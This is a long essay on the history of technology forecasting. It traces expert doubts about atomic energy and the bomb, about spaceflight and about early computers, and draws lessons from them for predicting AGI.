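Rutherford made his famous remark in September 1933, at the Leicester meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. He directed the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, where two discoveries in 1932 had raised hopes of atomic power. James Chadwick had identified the neutron, a particle with about the mass of a proton but no electric charge. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built a machine that fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei in two, and one newspaper story promised the complete abolition of manual labour.

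Sources differ on the wording of the remark. In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, Rutherford said it was moonshine to think we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". An editors' note in Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) gives two other versions. *Nature*'s summary, published within days, left out the qualifier and called such expectations "the merest moonshine". A 1939 biography has Rutherford saying that nobody could control atomic energy to any commercial value and that "we are not likely ever to be able to do so". The first version was true in 1933, but the last is a forecast that nuclear power stations proved wrong in the 1950s.

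Rutherford had a sound physical reason. A nucleus is a tiny target, and because it has a positive charge it repels any proton that comes near. In a lecture of January 1936 he estimated that only about one proton in a hundred million scored a hit on lithium, and each hit released some 17 million electron volts. With protons of a million electron volts each, the sum is

- energy in: 10⁸ × 10⁶ = 10¹⁴ electron volts
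- energy out: 1.7 × 10⁷ electron volts

so the experimenter spends about six million times what he gets back. Ernest Lawrence, who had invented the cyclotron, told a reporter in 1933 that this was "purely a matter of marksmanship". He would have needed to improve his aim several million times over, and no power station works that way today. Isidor Rabi of Columbia University sided with Rutherford.

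Some evidence suggests that Rutherford was less certain than he sounded. Around 1930 he took aside Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, and told him that experiments on the nucleus might one day matter to the country's defence. Hankey thought he meant it. If so, Rutherford's public scorn may have been partly for show, though Badash and colleagues can't tell whether he was following a hunch or making conversation. His 1936 lecture is better evidence, because in it he said that the neutron, which nuclei don't repel, opened up new possibilities if someone could find a way to produce slow neutrons in quantity using little energy. He didn't expect anyone to find one soon, and he died in 1937.

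### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, who had fled Berlin that spring, read about the speech in London. By his own account, he was still brooding on it when he stopped for a red light at Southampton Row. As he crossed the street, it occurred to him that an element that gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one could keep a reaction going by itself, provided there was enough of it. This would overcome Rutherford's objection, because nuclei don't repel neutrons and the reaction makes its own supply, so nobody has to spend energy accelerating them.

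Badash and colleagues give a different order of events, in which Szilard first visited Rutherford with a two-step scheme that used charged particles. Rutherford knew how rarely such particles hit anything, and he was appalled. Szilard told a friend that he "was thrown out of Rutherford's office". Badash and colleagues suggest that this reception may have turned his mind to neutrons. If they are right, the popular version, in which Szilard refuted Rutherford within a day, oversimplifies what happened.

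Szilard filed his first patent application on the nuclear chain reaction in March 1934. He worked out that a chain reaction has a critical size. In a small lump, most neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction stops, but in a large enough lump, more of them hit another nucleus and the reaction grows into an explosion. Because he had read Wells, Szilard did not want this to become public. He assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, which was the only way to keep it secret.

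Szilard had no material that would work in a bomb, or even a reactor. In one of the patent's schemes, neutrons pass back and forth between carbon and beryllium. This scheme depends on bound pairs of neutrons, which nobody had observed, and it would not have increased the number of neutrons. In another, beryllium releases two neutrons for each one it absorbs, but that reaction uses up energy. An early application also mentioned uranium and thorium as elements that could break up and release energy. Szilard picked them because they emit alpha particles, but emitting them does not show that an element can sustain a chain reaction, so he was right about uranium largely by luck.

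A physicist had good reason to doubt the nuclear chain reaction in 1934. It required an element with a property that no element was known to have, and Szilard's favourite candidate, beryllium, turned out to be wrong. He had relied on a published mass of helium that was inaccurate and implied that beryllium should fall apart and release energy. His colleagues dismissed the general idea of a chain reaction, not the details of his secret patent. He recalled that he talked to several physicists about the idea and could not interest them. One of them, Patrick Blackett, told him that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, but might in Russia.

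The doubters are easier to criticise for what they failed to try. Szilard wanted £2,000 to build apparatus and hire someone to test all 92 elements. The chemist Michael Polanyi thought the experiment worth doing, and Chaim Weizmann, the chemist and Zionist leader, tried to raise the money but couldn't. Someone who gave the chain reaction a 1% chance could still have thought it worth £2,000 to find out. The search would have reached uranium, which gives off neutrons when it splits, although a hired assistant might not have noticed them.

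Other physicists disagreed about whether nuclear energy could be released on a useful scale. In 1934 the Soviet theorist Lev Landau said that if somebody found a reaction that neutrons start and that releases more neutrons, "one is all set". Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive chain reactions in his Nobel lecture the next year. But Albert Einstein called efforts to release nuclear energy fruitless, according to a headline from December 1934. In 1936 Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the nucleus, told the Royal Danish Academy that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become".

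Szilard gave up too. The last element he hoped would work was indium, but experiments at Rochester, New York, ruled it out. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That same month, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were discovering that uranium atoms can split.

### Fission

Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without knowing it. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded it with neutrons and thought they were making new elements heavier than uranium. According to a recollection on the Nuclear Museum's website, they narrowly missed the truth because Fermi covered his samples with a thin sheet to block ordinary alpha particles, and the sheet also stopped the fragments of split nuclei. In Zurich, Paul Scherrer detected such fragments from thorium but concluded that his Geiger counter was faulty. The chemist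 Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the uranium nucleus might be breaking up, but she offered no proof and few people paid attention. Her idea seemed unlikely because in forty years nobody had seen a nucleus lose anything larger than an alpha particle.

Hahn and Strassmann were chemists, and they could not explain away the barium they found in their uranium. Barium is little more than half as heavy as uranium. Over Christmas, Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out how it got there. A neutron makes the uranium nucleus wobble like a drop of liquid. If the nucleus stretches far enough, the positive charges at its two ends push each other apart and it splits in two. Each split releases about 200 million electron volts, compared with a few electron volts for a chemical reaction.

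News of fission reached Princeton in mid-January 1939 and a conference in Washington on the 26th. When Robert Oppenheimer heard about it at Berkeley, he offered a theoretical proof that it was impossible. A few hours later a colleague showed him the pulses on an oscilloscope. Within minutes Oppenheimer suggested that fission should release neutrons, and he was soon talking about power and bombs. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that only Szilard and Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before fission was discovered, whereas Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week of one another once the news was out. Ord's count may be slightly low, because the Columbia physicist John Dunning wrote in his notebook that January that he had been considering such a reaction since 1932–35.

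### How a discovery changes a forecast

Ord puts the time from the discovery of fission to a working bomb at six and a half years. Suppose that in 1933 fission had the same 2% yearly chance as the breakthrough in the die-rolling example. The bomb would then have looked about 56 years away, fifty to discover fission and six and a half to build the bomb. On the day of the discovery, a well-informed forecaster should have cut the estimate to six and a half years.

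Under the same assumptions, the chance in September 1933 of a bomb by August 1945 was roughly 10% (1 − 0.98⁵·⁵), because fission had to be discovered within the first five and a half years. The 2% annual chance of discovery is only an illustration. The true chance was probably a good deal higher from 1934 onwards, because physicists came so close to finding fission, but nobody could have known that when nobody knew there was anything to find.

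This is why the lessons from doubts before 1938 differ from those of later doubts. Rutherford and Bohr correctly judged that the processes known at the time could not yield useful energy. Their mistake, if they made one, was to treat those processes as a guide to all possible ones. The believers had no better grounds for predicting a date. Szilard, the strongest believer, abandoned the idea in the same month that fission was discovered. The case supports Yudkowsky's claim that a breakthrough can look remote just before it happens, though this one looked remote to the leading enthusiast as well as to the sceptics.

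After the discovery of fission, estimates could rest on measurement. They depended on whether a splitting nucleus releases neutrons, and how many. In a Web of Stories recording, a physicist says that at the end of January 1939 nobody knew whether these extra neutrons existed. He explains that if each split caused two more, there would be about a thousand splits after ten steps and a million after twenty. He says fifty steps would be enough for an explosion, but that many would split less than a microgram of uranium, which is too little. A kilogram contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms and takes about 81 doublings. The difference hardly matters in practice, because the German physicist Siegfried Flügge calculated that the whole reaction would take less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

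### "Nuts!" and ten per cent

Szilard saw at once that the fragments of a uranium nucleus would be too heavy for their charge and should shed neutrons. He wanted physicists to keep quiet about this so that Germany would not learn of it, and around the start of February he asked Rabi to speak to Fermi, who had just moved to Columbia. Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi what he meant. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. When Rabi asked how remote, Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

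Yudkowsky's fire-alarm essay restates Fermi's 10% estimate as 90% confidence that a fission chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The arithmetic is right, but the word "impossible" makes the remark sound like a considered conclusion about the laws of nature. Fermi was guessing the result of an experiment that nobody had yet done. He had already thought of the chain reaction, had discussed it at the Washington meeting, and was setting up his own test for neutrons. The 10% figure also comes only from Szilard, who recorded the story on tape about twenty years later.

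Fermi's estimate of 10% was probably too low, since Szilard's argument about heavy fragments was available to him and Oppenheimer inferred within minutes that fission would release neutrons. But Fermi was estimating the chance both that fission would release neutrons and that they could sustain a chain reaction, and the second stayed in doubt for much longer. Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons on 3 March, after one afternoon's work, and Fermi's experiment soon confirmed the result. That summer Szilard and Fermi concluded that uranium mixed with ordinary water would sustain a chain reaction, but the physicist George Placzek showed them that it would not. Fermi's first reactor, which used graphite, did not run until December 1942.

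Szilard did not think he and Fermi disagreed about the probability of a chain reaction. He recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. People can disagree about what caution requires even when they accept the same odds.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, retells the episode and draws two lessons from it. The first is that someone can sometimes see that a technology is possible before everyone else does, and the second is that even a great expert's first intuition is a poor guide to drastic change. The supplement explicitly rejects a third lesson, that every remote danger deserves attention. The second lesson holds up well, because Fermi's "Nuts!" was a reaction rather than an argument, and he shifted his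 view once people argued with him.

The first lesson is weaker than it looks. In 1933 Szilard knew what would have to be true for a chain reaction to work, but not that it was true. Going straight from the street corner in 1933 to Fermi's reply, without mentioning fission, makes it seem that Fermi brushed off a finished idea. Fermi did agree in March 1939 to go along with the majority and hold the papers back, but then Joliot-Curie's team published in Paris, and the head of Columbia's physics department decided that everything should come out. The Columbia papers appeared on 15 April, so it is misleading to say only that Fermi wanted to publish and lost the argument.

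In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the defense of Fermi that the Earth would already have exploded if chain reactions were possible. They regard it as an excuse that people made up afterwards. They may be right about Fermi, but physicists did reason that way at the time. Rutherford once told a friend that he slept soundly because atomic disintegration, if feasible, would have happened long ago on such an ancient planet. Frisch likewise concluded in 1939 that uranium could not release enough neutrons for a chain reaction, since deposits of it still existed. The argument proves that uranium lying in the ground does not explode, but it does not apply to uranium that engineers have purified or arranged on purpose.

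### What the bomb would take

Once physicists had measured the neutrons released by fission, hardly anyone competent thought a chain reaction absurd, but doubts remained about a weapon. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, and only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the lighter form that a bomb needs. The two are chemically identical, so separating them is extremely laborious. In April 1939, the British physicists urging their government to buy up uranium gave a power source an even chance and thought an explosive far less likely. Szilard expected any bomb to be too heavy for an aeroplane. He told the banker Lewis Strauss that he doubted nuclear power would be profitable but feared that bombs were possible.

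Ord compares several early estimates with what the American project needed. His figures for the outcomes refer to the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima and the plants that supplied it.

| Estimate | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Francis Perrin, May 1939: smallest explosive mass of uranium | 44 tons, or 13 with a reflector | Under 26 kg of uranium-235 |
| Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, February 1940: the same for uranium-235 | "a pound or two" | Under 26 kg |
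| Bohr, 1939: industrial effort | The whole United States as "one huge factory" | 0.4% of GDP and 0.2% of the workforce at the peak |
| MAUD report, July 1941: uranium-235 in each bomb | 10 kg | About 51 kg |
| MAUD report: explosive power | 3,600 tons of TNT | About 13,000 tons |
| MAUD report: cost of the plant | $20 million | At least $870 million |
| MAUD report: running cost of each bomb | $1.4 million | About $97 million |

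Frisch and Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, made a different calculation from Perrin, who worked with Joliot-Curie in Paris. They were the first to consider fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235. With slow neutrons, the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had reacted, and the bomb would fizzle. Their estimate of the critical mass was too small, perhaps by a factor of thirty or more, but Perrin's estimate of tons had been much further from the truth. Their memorandum led the British government to set up a committee, code-named MAUD, whose report of July 1941 summed up what Britain knew.

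Bohr was right that separating uranium would take an industrial-scale effort. The separation plants and their site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, accounted for 60% of the project's spending, and when Bohr saw their scale he joked that he had been right all along. But as a claim about what a country could afford, his remark was wrong by a factor of about 250. At its peak in June 1944, the project employed about 125,000 people, fewer than one in five hundred American workers. Its total cost of $1.83 billion equaled about nine days of American war spending. Bohr had judged the effort by the standards of peacetime physics, where a $1,500 grant was generous.

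The MAUD report was too optimistic. It underestimated the cost of the plant by a factor of more than 40 and the cost of running it by a factor of about 70. Part of the gap arose because the Americans were in a hurry and built several kinds of separation plant at once, and because they used five or six times as much uranium in each bomb as the report assumed. Per kilogram of uranium, the running cost was still about 12 to 14 times the estimate. The largest plant alone cost about $480 million, more than twenty times the report's estimate of $20 million.

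The experts who persuaded governments to act badly underestimated the cost, and their mistake helped the project. Badash and colleagues remark that history might have been different if anyone had foreseen the final bill of two billion dollars. The physics in the MAUD report was good enough to plan with, since its estimate of the explosive power was within a factor of four. The insiders of 1941 were therefore reliable on whether a bomb was possible, but not on how much it would cost.

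### Secrecy

In 1939 outsiders could learn nearly everything insiders knew. Joliot-Curie's team reported in *Nature* in April that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Within a week, German officials met secretly and British officials began trying to secure Belgian uranium. The New York Times discussed atomic explosions openly, and its science writer William Laurence claimed that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole a hundred miles wide. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person that year could have known that atomic weapons were conceivable. Most physicists who thought about such weapons still expected the next generation to build them.

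After self-censorship began in the United States in mid-1940, outsiders had to rely on older evidence. They had Perrin's estimate that a critical mass would weigh tons and Bohr's view that building a bomb would require turning a whole country into a factory, but not the memorandum by Frisch and Peierls. An outside physicist who still thought in 1942 that a bomb was decades away may have reasoned well from the evidence he had. He also couldn't visit Fermi's reactor, whereas Dayton's reporters could have taken a tram to see the Wright brothers fly. This weakens the bomb as evidence that outsiders are slow to accept what insiders know, because governments were deliberately keeping outsiders ignorant. People outside AI companies have a milder version of this problem with unreleased models.

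Secrecy also kept insiders from learning what other insiders knew. For two years the American programme did not consider fast neutrons, which British scientists already knew were essential. Britain sent the MAUD report, but Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. The best-informed people in a secret field may therefore not know that they are, and an official who asks the wrong insider can get an answer that is two years out of date.

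Soviet physicists guessed that America was working on a bomb when well-known scientists stopped appearing in the journals, and Soviet spies then supplied thousands of pages of detail. Ord thinks that if a leading AI developer kept its work as secret as the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, its key ideas would still reach rivals in two months to two years. He also argues that one of the most valuable secrets was that a bomb could work. Until Hiroshima, a government that funded a bomb project risked getting nothing for its money. The bombing showed every government that enough effort would succeed, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme.

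### Whether Szilard's foresight helped

Szilard saw the danger at least five years before almost anyone else, but the world seems to have gained little from his foresight at first. His secret patent protected nothing, because it contained no method that worked. In 1939 he had a short head start, since he already understood chain reactions and had a block of beryllium made for experiments of this kind, but Fermi and the Paris group found the neutrons released by fission at about the same time he did. His first campaign for secrecy collapsed within weeks.

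The letter Szilard drafted for Einstein to send to President Roosevelt in August 1939 got the government only slightly involved. For three years, a badly run committee and similar bodies oversaw the work, and the United States spent about $15 million. In the three years after September 1942, it spent more than a hundred times as much. Ord attributes the increase mainly to the British results and to lobbying by Oliphant and Lawrence. Badash and colleagues think a bomb project would probably have started without Einstein's letter.

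Szilard's best claim to have made a difference is that he persuaded Fermi not to publish his results on graphite. A reactor needs a material to slow its neutrons, and graphite works well if it is pure enough. German physicists measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and ruled it out. They never discovered the error, and they had to depend on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Fermi's paper might have corrected them. But Soviet physicists published an accurate account of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed it.

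## Rockets and spaceflight

Spaceflight required no new physics. The theory of the rocket follows from Newton's laws, and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published its central equation in 1903. A critic in 1920 or 1940 could therefore check most of the enthusiasts' claims by calculation. Several critics did so and got the wrong answer, usually because they were solving the wrong problem.

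### The rocket equation

A rocket moves forward by throwing part of its own mass backwards. Each small puff of exhaust raises the rocket's speed by the exhaust speed times the puff's share of the mass that remains. The rocket gets lighter as it burns, so the last kilogram of fuel adds far more speed than the first. The sum of all these gains is

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

- Δv is the total change in speed that the engine can produce, ignoring gravity and air resistance.
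- vₑ is the speed at which the exhaust leaves the rocket.
- m₀ is the mass at ignition, including the fuel and the oxygen to burn it.
- m₁ is the mass once the fuel is gone: tanks, engines and cargo.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The rocket equation can be rearranged to give the ratio of fuelled to empty mass needed to reach a speed Δv with an exhaust speed vₑ, m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/vₑ). Escaping the Earth requires a speed of about 11.2 km/s. An early engine burning alcohol or kerosene might have an exhaust speed of about 2.5 km/s, and the maximum for hydrogen and oxygen is close to 4.4 km/s.

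| Exhaust speed | Δv ÷ vₑ | Fuelled ÷ empty mass | Fuel as a share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 km/s | 4.48 | 88 | 98.9% |
| 4.4 km/s | 2.55 | 12.7 | 92.2% |

The first case requires a rocket whose tanks, engines and cargo together weigh no more than 11 kilograms in every ton, which nobody could build. The German V-2, the largest rocket of the Second World War, weighed 12.5 tons at launch, of which a little over two-thirds was fuel, according to a British engineer's paper now online as Perring (2019).

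Staging solves the problem. Suppose that tanks and engines make up a tenth of the weight of any rocket, not counting its cargo. Even with no cargo, its mass ratio cannot exceed 10, so it can reach at most 5.8 km/s with the slower exhaust and 10.1 km/s with the faster, both too slow to escape the Earth. But if engineers stack three rockets and drop each one when it is empty, the next doesn't have to accelerate the dead weight, and each stage supplies only a third of the speed. On these assumptions, a rocket that sends one ton away from the Earth must weigh about 380 tons at launch with the slower exhaust and 21 tons with the faster. A real rocket must weigh more, because gravity and air resistance slow it down.

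Tsiolkovsky's work was almost unknown outside Russia, so it is a little unfair to blame Western critics for missing it. But the American physicist Robert Goddard and Hermann Oberth, a German-speaking physicist from Transylvania, independently derived the same equation, and the Smithsonian Institution published Goddard's results in 1919. Staging had also appeared in print. In 1929 an American science fiction magazine printed a German novel whose moonship, as Carter describes it in *Rockets to the Moon*, is a well-planned three-stage rocket.

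### Errors of physics

On 13 January 1920 the New York Times mocked Goddard in an editorial called "A Severe Strain on Credulity". The writer accepted part of Goddard's plan, though people remember the editorial as a flat denial of spaceflight. *In 1920 The New York Times Didn't Understand Vacuums* reprints the text, which calls the rocket "a practicable, and therefore promising device" for carrying instruments to the top of the atmosphere. The writer wrongly thought the rocket would fail above that height because it would have no air to push against. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor* quotes his claim that Goddard did not know "the relation of action to reaction".

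A rocket pushes against its own exhaust, so the rocket equation contains no term for the air. Goddard fired a revolver in a vacuum and showed that it still recoiled. The editorial writer thought a rocket needed air to push against, and the editorial's last lines, reproduced on the blog We Love Garrett Reisman (2008), follow logically from that mistake. He conceded that if the rocket gained enough speed before leaving the atmosphere, "it may reach the moon".

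The Times printed a correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 launched. It wrote that further experiments had confirmed Newton and added, as *Something Better than a Vacuum Against Which to React* quotes it, "The Times regrets the error." The 1920 editorial is poor evidence of what informed people thought at the time. Smithsonian Magazine reports that most newspapers greeted Goddard's idea with intense curiosity, but their articles are not reprinted.

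Bickerton's 1926 argument is better than the Times editorial because it includes numbers. Like Campbell's, described below, it is known mainly through Clarke, a member of the British Interplanetary Society who admitted that he enjoyed saying "I told you so". In the chapter that Fabius Maximus reprints, Bickerton calculates that a gram moving at seven miles a second has 15,180 calories of energy, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases fewer than 1,500. Both figures are about right. But the explosive itself doesn't need to reach that speed, because it can burn near the ground and give its energy to something lighter.

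Bickerton's argument fails even on his own figure. If an engine turned all 1,500 calories into motion, the exhaust would leave at about 3.5 km/s, and the rocket equation would then require about 24 kilograms at launch for each kilogram that escaped. Clarke's rough estimate of at least ten came from the energy alone and left out the energy that the exhaust carries away. According to an editor's note in the Fabius Maximus version, Bickerton was discussing a cannon, but the argument would still fail because a cannon also leaves its explosive behind.

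In 1938, after Orson Welles's radio play about a Martian invasion frightened listeners, the news agency Science Service tried to calm them. According to Carter, it said that a rocket could not, even in theory, carry enough fuel to escape Mars, whose gravity is weaker than Earth's. Escaping Mars takes a speed of about 5 km/s. With an exhaust speed of 2.5 km/s, a rocket would have to weigh 7.4 times as much fueled as empty, which a well-built single-stage rocket could manage.

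The Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell dismissed a return trip to the Moon in the Philosophical Magazine in January 1941, calculating that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound there and back. Clarke found no fault in the mathematics, but he blamed Campbell's assumptions that the rocket would follow a path that wasted energy and would accelerate so slowly that it burned most of its fuel fighting gravity near the Earth. A rocket whose upward thrust is twice its weight uses half of that thrust to hold itself up, while one whose thrust is only 1.1 times its weight uses ten-elevenths.

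Clarke put the correct figure at very roughly one ton per pound, so Campbell's was too high by a factor of a million. The natural logarithm of the ratio of launch weight to payload is about 21.5 for Campbell's figure and 7.7 for Clarke's. By the rocket equation, overstating the required Δv by a factor of only 2.8 would produce that error at the same exhaust speed. Launch weight rises exponentially with the required speed, so a forecaster who is moderately pessimistic about each input can arrive at an absurd total.

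Better estimates already existed. In 1938 an Australian professor, A. D. Ross, described a British plan for a 5,000-ton moonship with a 20-ton cabin, which would burn three successive charges of hydrogen and oxygen (*Rocket Ship Plans*, Papers Past). The British Interplanetary Society finished its own study of a crewed landing in 1939 and estimated that it would need at least 1,000 tons of fuel (*The Union Jack on the Moon*, io9). The Saturn V rocket that launched the Apollo crews carried more than twice that, so the amateurs' estimate was too low, but it was far closer than Campbell's.

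One reasonable objection from these years was that the acceleration would crush the pilot. It led T. O'Conor Sloane, who edited the science fiction magazine *Amazing Stories*, to doubt that space travel could happen, though he published many stories about it. At three times the acceleration of gravity, a ship takes a little over six minutes to reach escape speed. Whether a person could bear that and still work depended on human physiology rather than rocket design, and Carter says that test flights and centrifuge experiments settled the question only in the late 1950s.

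### Long-range missiles

Vannevar Bush's doubts in December 1945 were about engineering and war. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had raised similar doubts in the House of Lords on 30 May that year. Lord Brabazon, an aviation pioneer, had said there was "no limit at all" to the range of a rocket because the air is so thin at the heights it reaches. Cherwell replied that a missile's usefulness also depends on the damage it does, its accuracy and its cheapness, and he warned against an expensive missile that nearly always misses (Hansard, 1945).

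Clarke reports that Cherwell also worked out in his head that a very long-range rocket must be more than 90% fuel. That is correct for a single-stage rocket. A range of 3,000 miles takes a speed of about 5.8 km/s, and with an exhaust speed of 2.5 km/s, the rocket must weigh about 10 times as much at launch as it does after burning its fuel. Cherwell let his listeners conclude that the payload would be too small to matter. That was true of ordinary explosives, but ten weeks after his speech an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. Cherwell had advised Churchill on the bomb project and could not discuss it in public, so the speech is weak evidence of what he privately expected.

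Bush did not have that excuse in December. He told the senators that nobody in the world knew how to build a 3,000-mile rocket that would carry an atomic bomb and land exactly on a chosen city, and he thought "we can leave that out of our thinking". The bomb weighed about five tons. A two-stage rocket of the kind described above, allowing 1.2 km/s for gravity and air resistance, would have to weigh about 190 tons to carry it. Clarke's figure is 200 tons, about sixteen times the weight of a V-2. The Germans had lost three V-2s before the fourth flew 170 kilometres.

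Bush was right about the state of engineering, but some of his colleagues were already looking further ahead. The air force reports that Gorn and von Kármán present were written at the end of the war, and their list of illustrations includes a "6000-Mile Rocket". Bush's mistake was to assume that the bomb would not change. Within a decade, Clarke says, hydrogen bombs had made warheads five times lighter and several hundred times more powerful. The lower weight weakened the objection about weight, and the greater power weakened the objection about accuracy. The radius of destruction grows roughly as the cube root of the energy, so a bomb 300 times as powerful can miss by nearly seven times the distance and still destroy its target.

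Clarke is too harsh when he calls the American neglect of long-range rockets "the greatest failure of nerve in history". The early atomic bombs were so weak that an inaccurate missile was a poor investment, and the hydrogen bomb was still only an idea in 1945. His best evidence is that the Soviet government faced the same problem and built a 200-ton rocket anyway. By the time it was ready, Soviet warheads no longer required such a large rocket, but the extra power was ideal for launching satellites.

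### Woolley's "utter bilge"

Richard Woolley dismissed spaceflight twice, twenty years apart. In his 1936 review of Cleator's book, he wrote of "difficulties of so fundamental a nature" that he had to reject the whole scheme. He does not identify any of them in the passage Clarke quotes. Woolley was 29 at the time, so he does not fit Clarke's law about elderly scientists.

Woolley made his famous remark in January 1956, when reporters met him at London Airport on his arrival to become Astronomer Royal. Time's *Science* reports that he dismissed interplanetary travel as "utter bilge" and doubted that anyone would ever pay for it. He also asked what good it would do. According to Watson's *Reaching for the Stars*, he added that the same money spent on astronomical equipment would teach us much more about the universe. These objections were about cost and usefulness, not physics.

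Woolley may not have been dismissing space travel itself. In the Spectator of 6 January, Pharos (1956) reported that his target was "all this talk of interplanetary travel". Dworetsky, an astronomer at University College London, later gave a similar version in a letter to Times Higher Education, in which Woolley dismissed "all this writing about space travel" and added that going to the Moon would cost as much as a major war. Dworetsky says that Woolley knew about the plans to launch small satellites, and that his one failure of vision was to rule out that a great power would pay for the trip to gain prestige. This reading is charitable to Woolley, but it fits the report in Time.

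Woolley's remark was a good forecast of cost. Apollo cost about $25 billion, and the Korean War had cost the United States about $30 billion in early-1950s dollars, which were worth more. Enthusiasts after the war had told *Time* that $4 billion would be enough. Woolley was wrong about whether anyone would pay, which is a political question on which an astronomer has no special authority.

McCrea writes in *Richard van der Riet Woolley 1906-1986* that Woolley had just got off a delayed 36-hour flight when he made his remark about spaceflight, and that people should forget it. McCrea is more critical of Woolley's later obstinacy about space research, which apparently held Britain back. By then Woolley was objecting to how money was spent, because he thought the funds going into European space projects could have transformed ground-based astronomy.

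Sixteen months after the airport interview, and a few months before the first satellite, a member of the British Interplanetary Society compared Woolley with Simon Newcomb in *Going Up* (The Spectator, 1957). He also noted that almost everyone accepted ideas that had seemed eccentric eight or ten years earlier. The comparison with Newcomb was unnecessary by then, because people could judge spaceflight by the rockets that already existed.

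### After Apollo

The first Moon landing came less than twelve years after the first satellite, and many people expected that pace to continue. In September 1969 a group under Vice President Spiro Agnew offered President Nixon a programme that included a large space station, a Moon base and a landing on Mars. The fastest schedule put the Mars landing in the early 1980s. More than 90,000 people joined the airline Pan Am's waiting list for flights to the Moon. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody landed there in the next half-century.

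The halt came because the American government stopped paying for the flights, not because of a physical limit. Six landings had shown that the method worked, and a small Moon base would mostly have needed more of the same flights. A Mars expedition would have raised harder problems, such as keeping a crew alive for two years or more. NASA's share of federal spending fell from a peak of about 4.4% in 1966 to about 1% by 1975. NASA had stopped ordering Saturn V rockets in 1968, before the first Moon landing.

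Congress paid for Apollo chiefly to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, so later landings added little once the first had succeeded. The atomic bomb also began as a government project with a single purpose, but each additional bomb still added to a country's arsenal. Moon flights also remained too expensive to attract other customers, because every mission used up a rocket of nearly 3,000 tons to bring home a cabin weighing about five tons.

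Clarke wrote that people will achieve anything theoretically possible "if it is desired greatly enough". Apollo and the absence of Moon bases both fit this rule, so it predicts little without a separate forecast of what people will want and pay for. A technology arrives as soon as one sponsor is willing to pay for it once, but it spreads only if many users find each further unit worth its price. Woolley overlooked the possibility that one sponsor would pay, and the people on Pan Am's list assumed that many users would follow.

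Communication satellites did attract paying customers. The Adam Smith Institute's *Reasons for optimism* names these satellites, which relayed television from fixed positions above the Earth, among the first big earners in space. They used the same kinds of rocket as the Moon flights and were subject to the same rocket equation, but broadcasters and telephone companies were willing to pay for further launches.

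Predicting that some laboratory will build AGI is likewise separate from predicting that AGI will change how most people live. Building it depends on whether one well-funded group can do it, while its effect on most people depends on what each use costs and who wants it. When Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon in 1969, there was already public evidence about how widely spaceflight would spread, since NASA's budget had been shrinking for three years.

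## Computers

Most critics of the computer accepted that a government or a laboratory might pay for one, but doubted that many other people would ever want one. Hardly anyone called it impossible. The English mathematician Charles Babbage had a small calculating machine working in 1822, so later critics could not easily deny that machines can do arithmetic.

The closest case of doubt about whether computers could work came during the Second World War. Thomas Flowers, an engineer at the British Post Office, proposed an electronic codebreaking machine with about 1,600 vacuum tubes, the glass devices used as switches before the transistor. Tubes were known for burning out, and the codebreakers at Bletchley Park gave him no official encouragement. But Flowers had already designed telephone equipment that ran more than three thousand tubes continuously. He built the machine anyway and called it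 Colossus, and the codebreakers were using it by February 1944, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*.

### Airy and Babbage's engine

Babbage designed his Difference Engine to calculate and print mathematical tables using only addition. In the list of squares 1, 4, 9, 16, the gaps are 3, 5 and 7, and each gap is 2 larger than the one before. A machine can extend the list by repeatedly adding 2 to the last gap, then adding the new gap to the last square. The chemist William Wollaston tried an early model and found it very pretty, but he could not see how to make it productive.

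The British government spent about £17,000 on a full-sized version of Babbage's engine. Work stopped in 1833, when Babbage's engineer walked out in a dispute over payment. In September 1842 the Chancellor of the Exchequer wanted advice on what to do with the project. George Biddell Airy, the Astronomer Royal and in practice the government's scientific adviser, told the Treasury that the engine was "useless", and the government abandoned it. The Computer History Museum's *George Biddell Airy* calls his opposition reasoned and credible, but notes that he considered only the engine's use for making tables, mainly at his own observatory in Greenwich.

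Airy recalls in his *Autobiography of Sir George Biddell Airy* that in 1839 he had six and sometimes seven "computers", people who calculated for a living, constantly at work in one room. If each earned £60 a year, which is only a guess, £17,000 would have paid all seven for forty years. The engine would have had to do far more than replace them to be worth the money.

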